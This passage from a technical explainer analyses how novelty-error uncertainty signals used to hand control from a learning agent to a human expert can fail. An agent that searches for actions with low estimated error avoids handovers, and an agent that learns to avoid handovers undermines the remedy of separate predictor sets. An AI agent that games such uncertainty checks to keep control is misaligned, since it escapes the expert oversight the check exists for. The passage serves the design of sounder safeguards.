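| 10 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.78 |

Suppose the posterior variance is 1 for every action, and the agent hands over control to the expert when the estimate is above 0.5. At k = 10, an action chosen in advance triggers a handover 89% of the time. If the agent instead searches 100 actions for the lowest estimate, it will almost certainly find one below 0.5, so it almost never hands over control.

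Similar actions have similar errors, so 100 real candidates are usually equivalent to fewer than 100 independent ones, but gradient descent can search far more than 100. In Nikulin and colleagues' simplified test, the agent with the successful target moved towards the recorded actions as its penalty fell. This suggests it was mostly finding familiar actions rather than actions whose errors were low by chance.

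The user can avoid the selection effect by training a separate set of target-predictor pairs. The agent uses one set to choose an action, and the system uses the other to decide whether to hand over. The choice then gives no information about the errors in the second set, so the expected error there is again at least the posterior variance. This protection weakens if the agent learns to avoid handovers, because its choices then depend on the second set too.

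The same effect can arise when a system chooses between controllers. Yoshioka and Hashimoto improved performance by switching between trained controllers according to a reliability score for the current state. They used their own score, not the distillation error. If the system used distillation errors instead, with a separate pair for each of ten controllers, the lowest error at k = 10 would typically be 0.43, even if the posterior variance was 1 for all ten.

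### Data the agent gathers itself

An agent that collects its own data can create a similar bias. In RND, the agent receives the novelty reward only after reaching a state, so the reward gives no information about the target's values elsewhere. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this reward can't encourage an agent to try an action for the first time. Their agent trains several predictors on random targets and adds the largest error for each available action to that action's estimated value, even if it has never tried the action.

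This encourages first visits, but it also means the agent looks at errors before choosing where to collect data. Suppose 100 untried actions each have a posterior variance of 1 and independent errors, and the agent tries them in order of their average squared error, highest first. After it has tried half, the estimates for the remaining 50 average about 0.65 at k = 10 and 0.95 at k = 512. If a system used the same networks to decide when to hand over control, it would underestimate the uncertainty of the actions the agent had not tried.

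Wahab and colleagues also argue that ordinary distillation is "likely to concentrate too quickly" in reinforcement learning, because the error at a visited state can fall to zero even if the agent has learned nothing about the states that follow. In their method, each predictor therefore learns from the difference between the target's value at one step and its discounted value at the next.

Suppose the target's values at two successive steps are independent with variance 1, and the discount is 0.9. After one transition, the predictor has learned only the difference between the first value and 0.9 times the second. The posterior variance at the first step is then 1 − 1/1.81, or about 0.45, instead of zero. It falls further as the agent learns about the second step. Such a signal might warn an expert before the robot reaches an unfamiliar state, but Wahab and colleagues tested it only for exploration.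 Their agent did better than RND on several standard exploration problems.

Biré and colleagues' procedure can leave gaps in the training data because it records states only while the expert is in control, and the expert takes over only when the error is high. If the error at an unfamiliar state is low by chance, the agent keeps control and the state is not recorded. The next round uses the same target, so the system will probably miss that state again.

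Drawing a new target and training a new predictor for each round would make repeated misses less likely. At k = 10, each new pair has a 40% chance of missing a state whose posterior variance is 20% above a fixed threshold. If that variance stays the same, the chance of missing the state five times in a row is about 1%.
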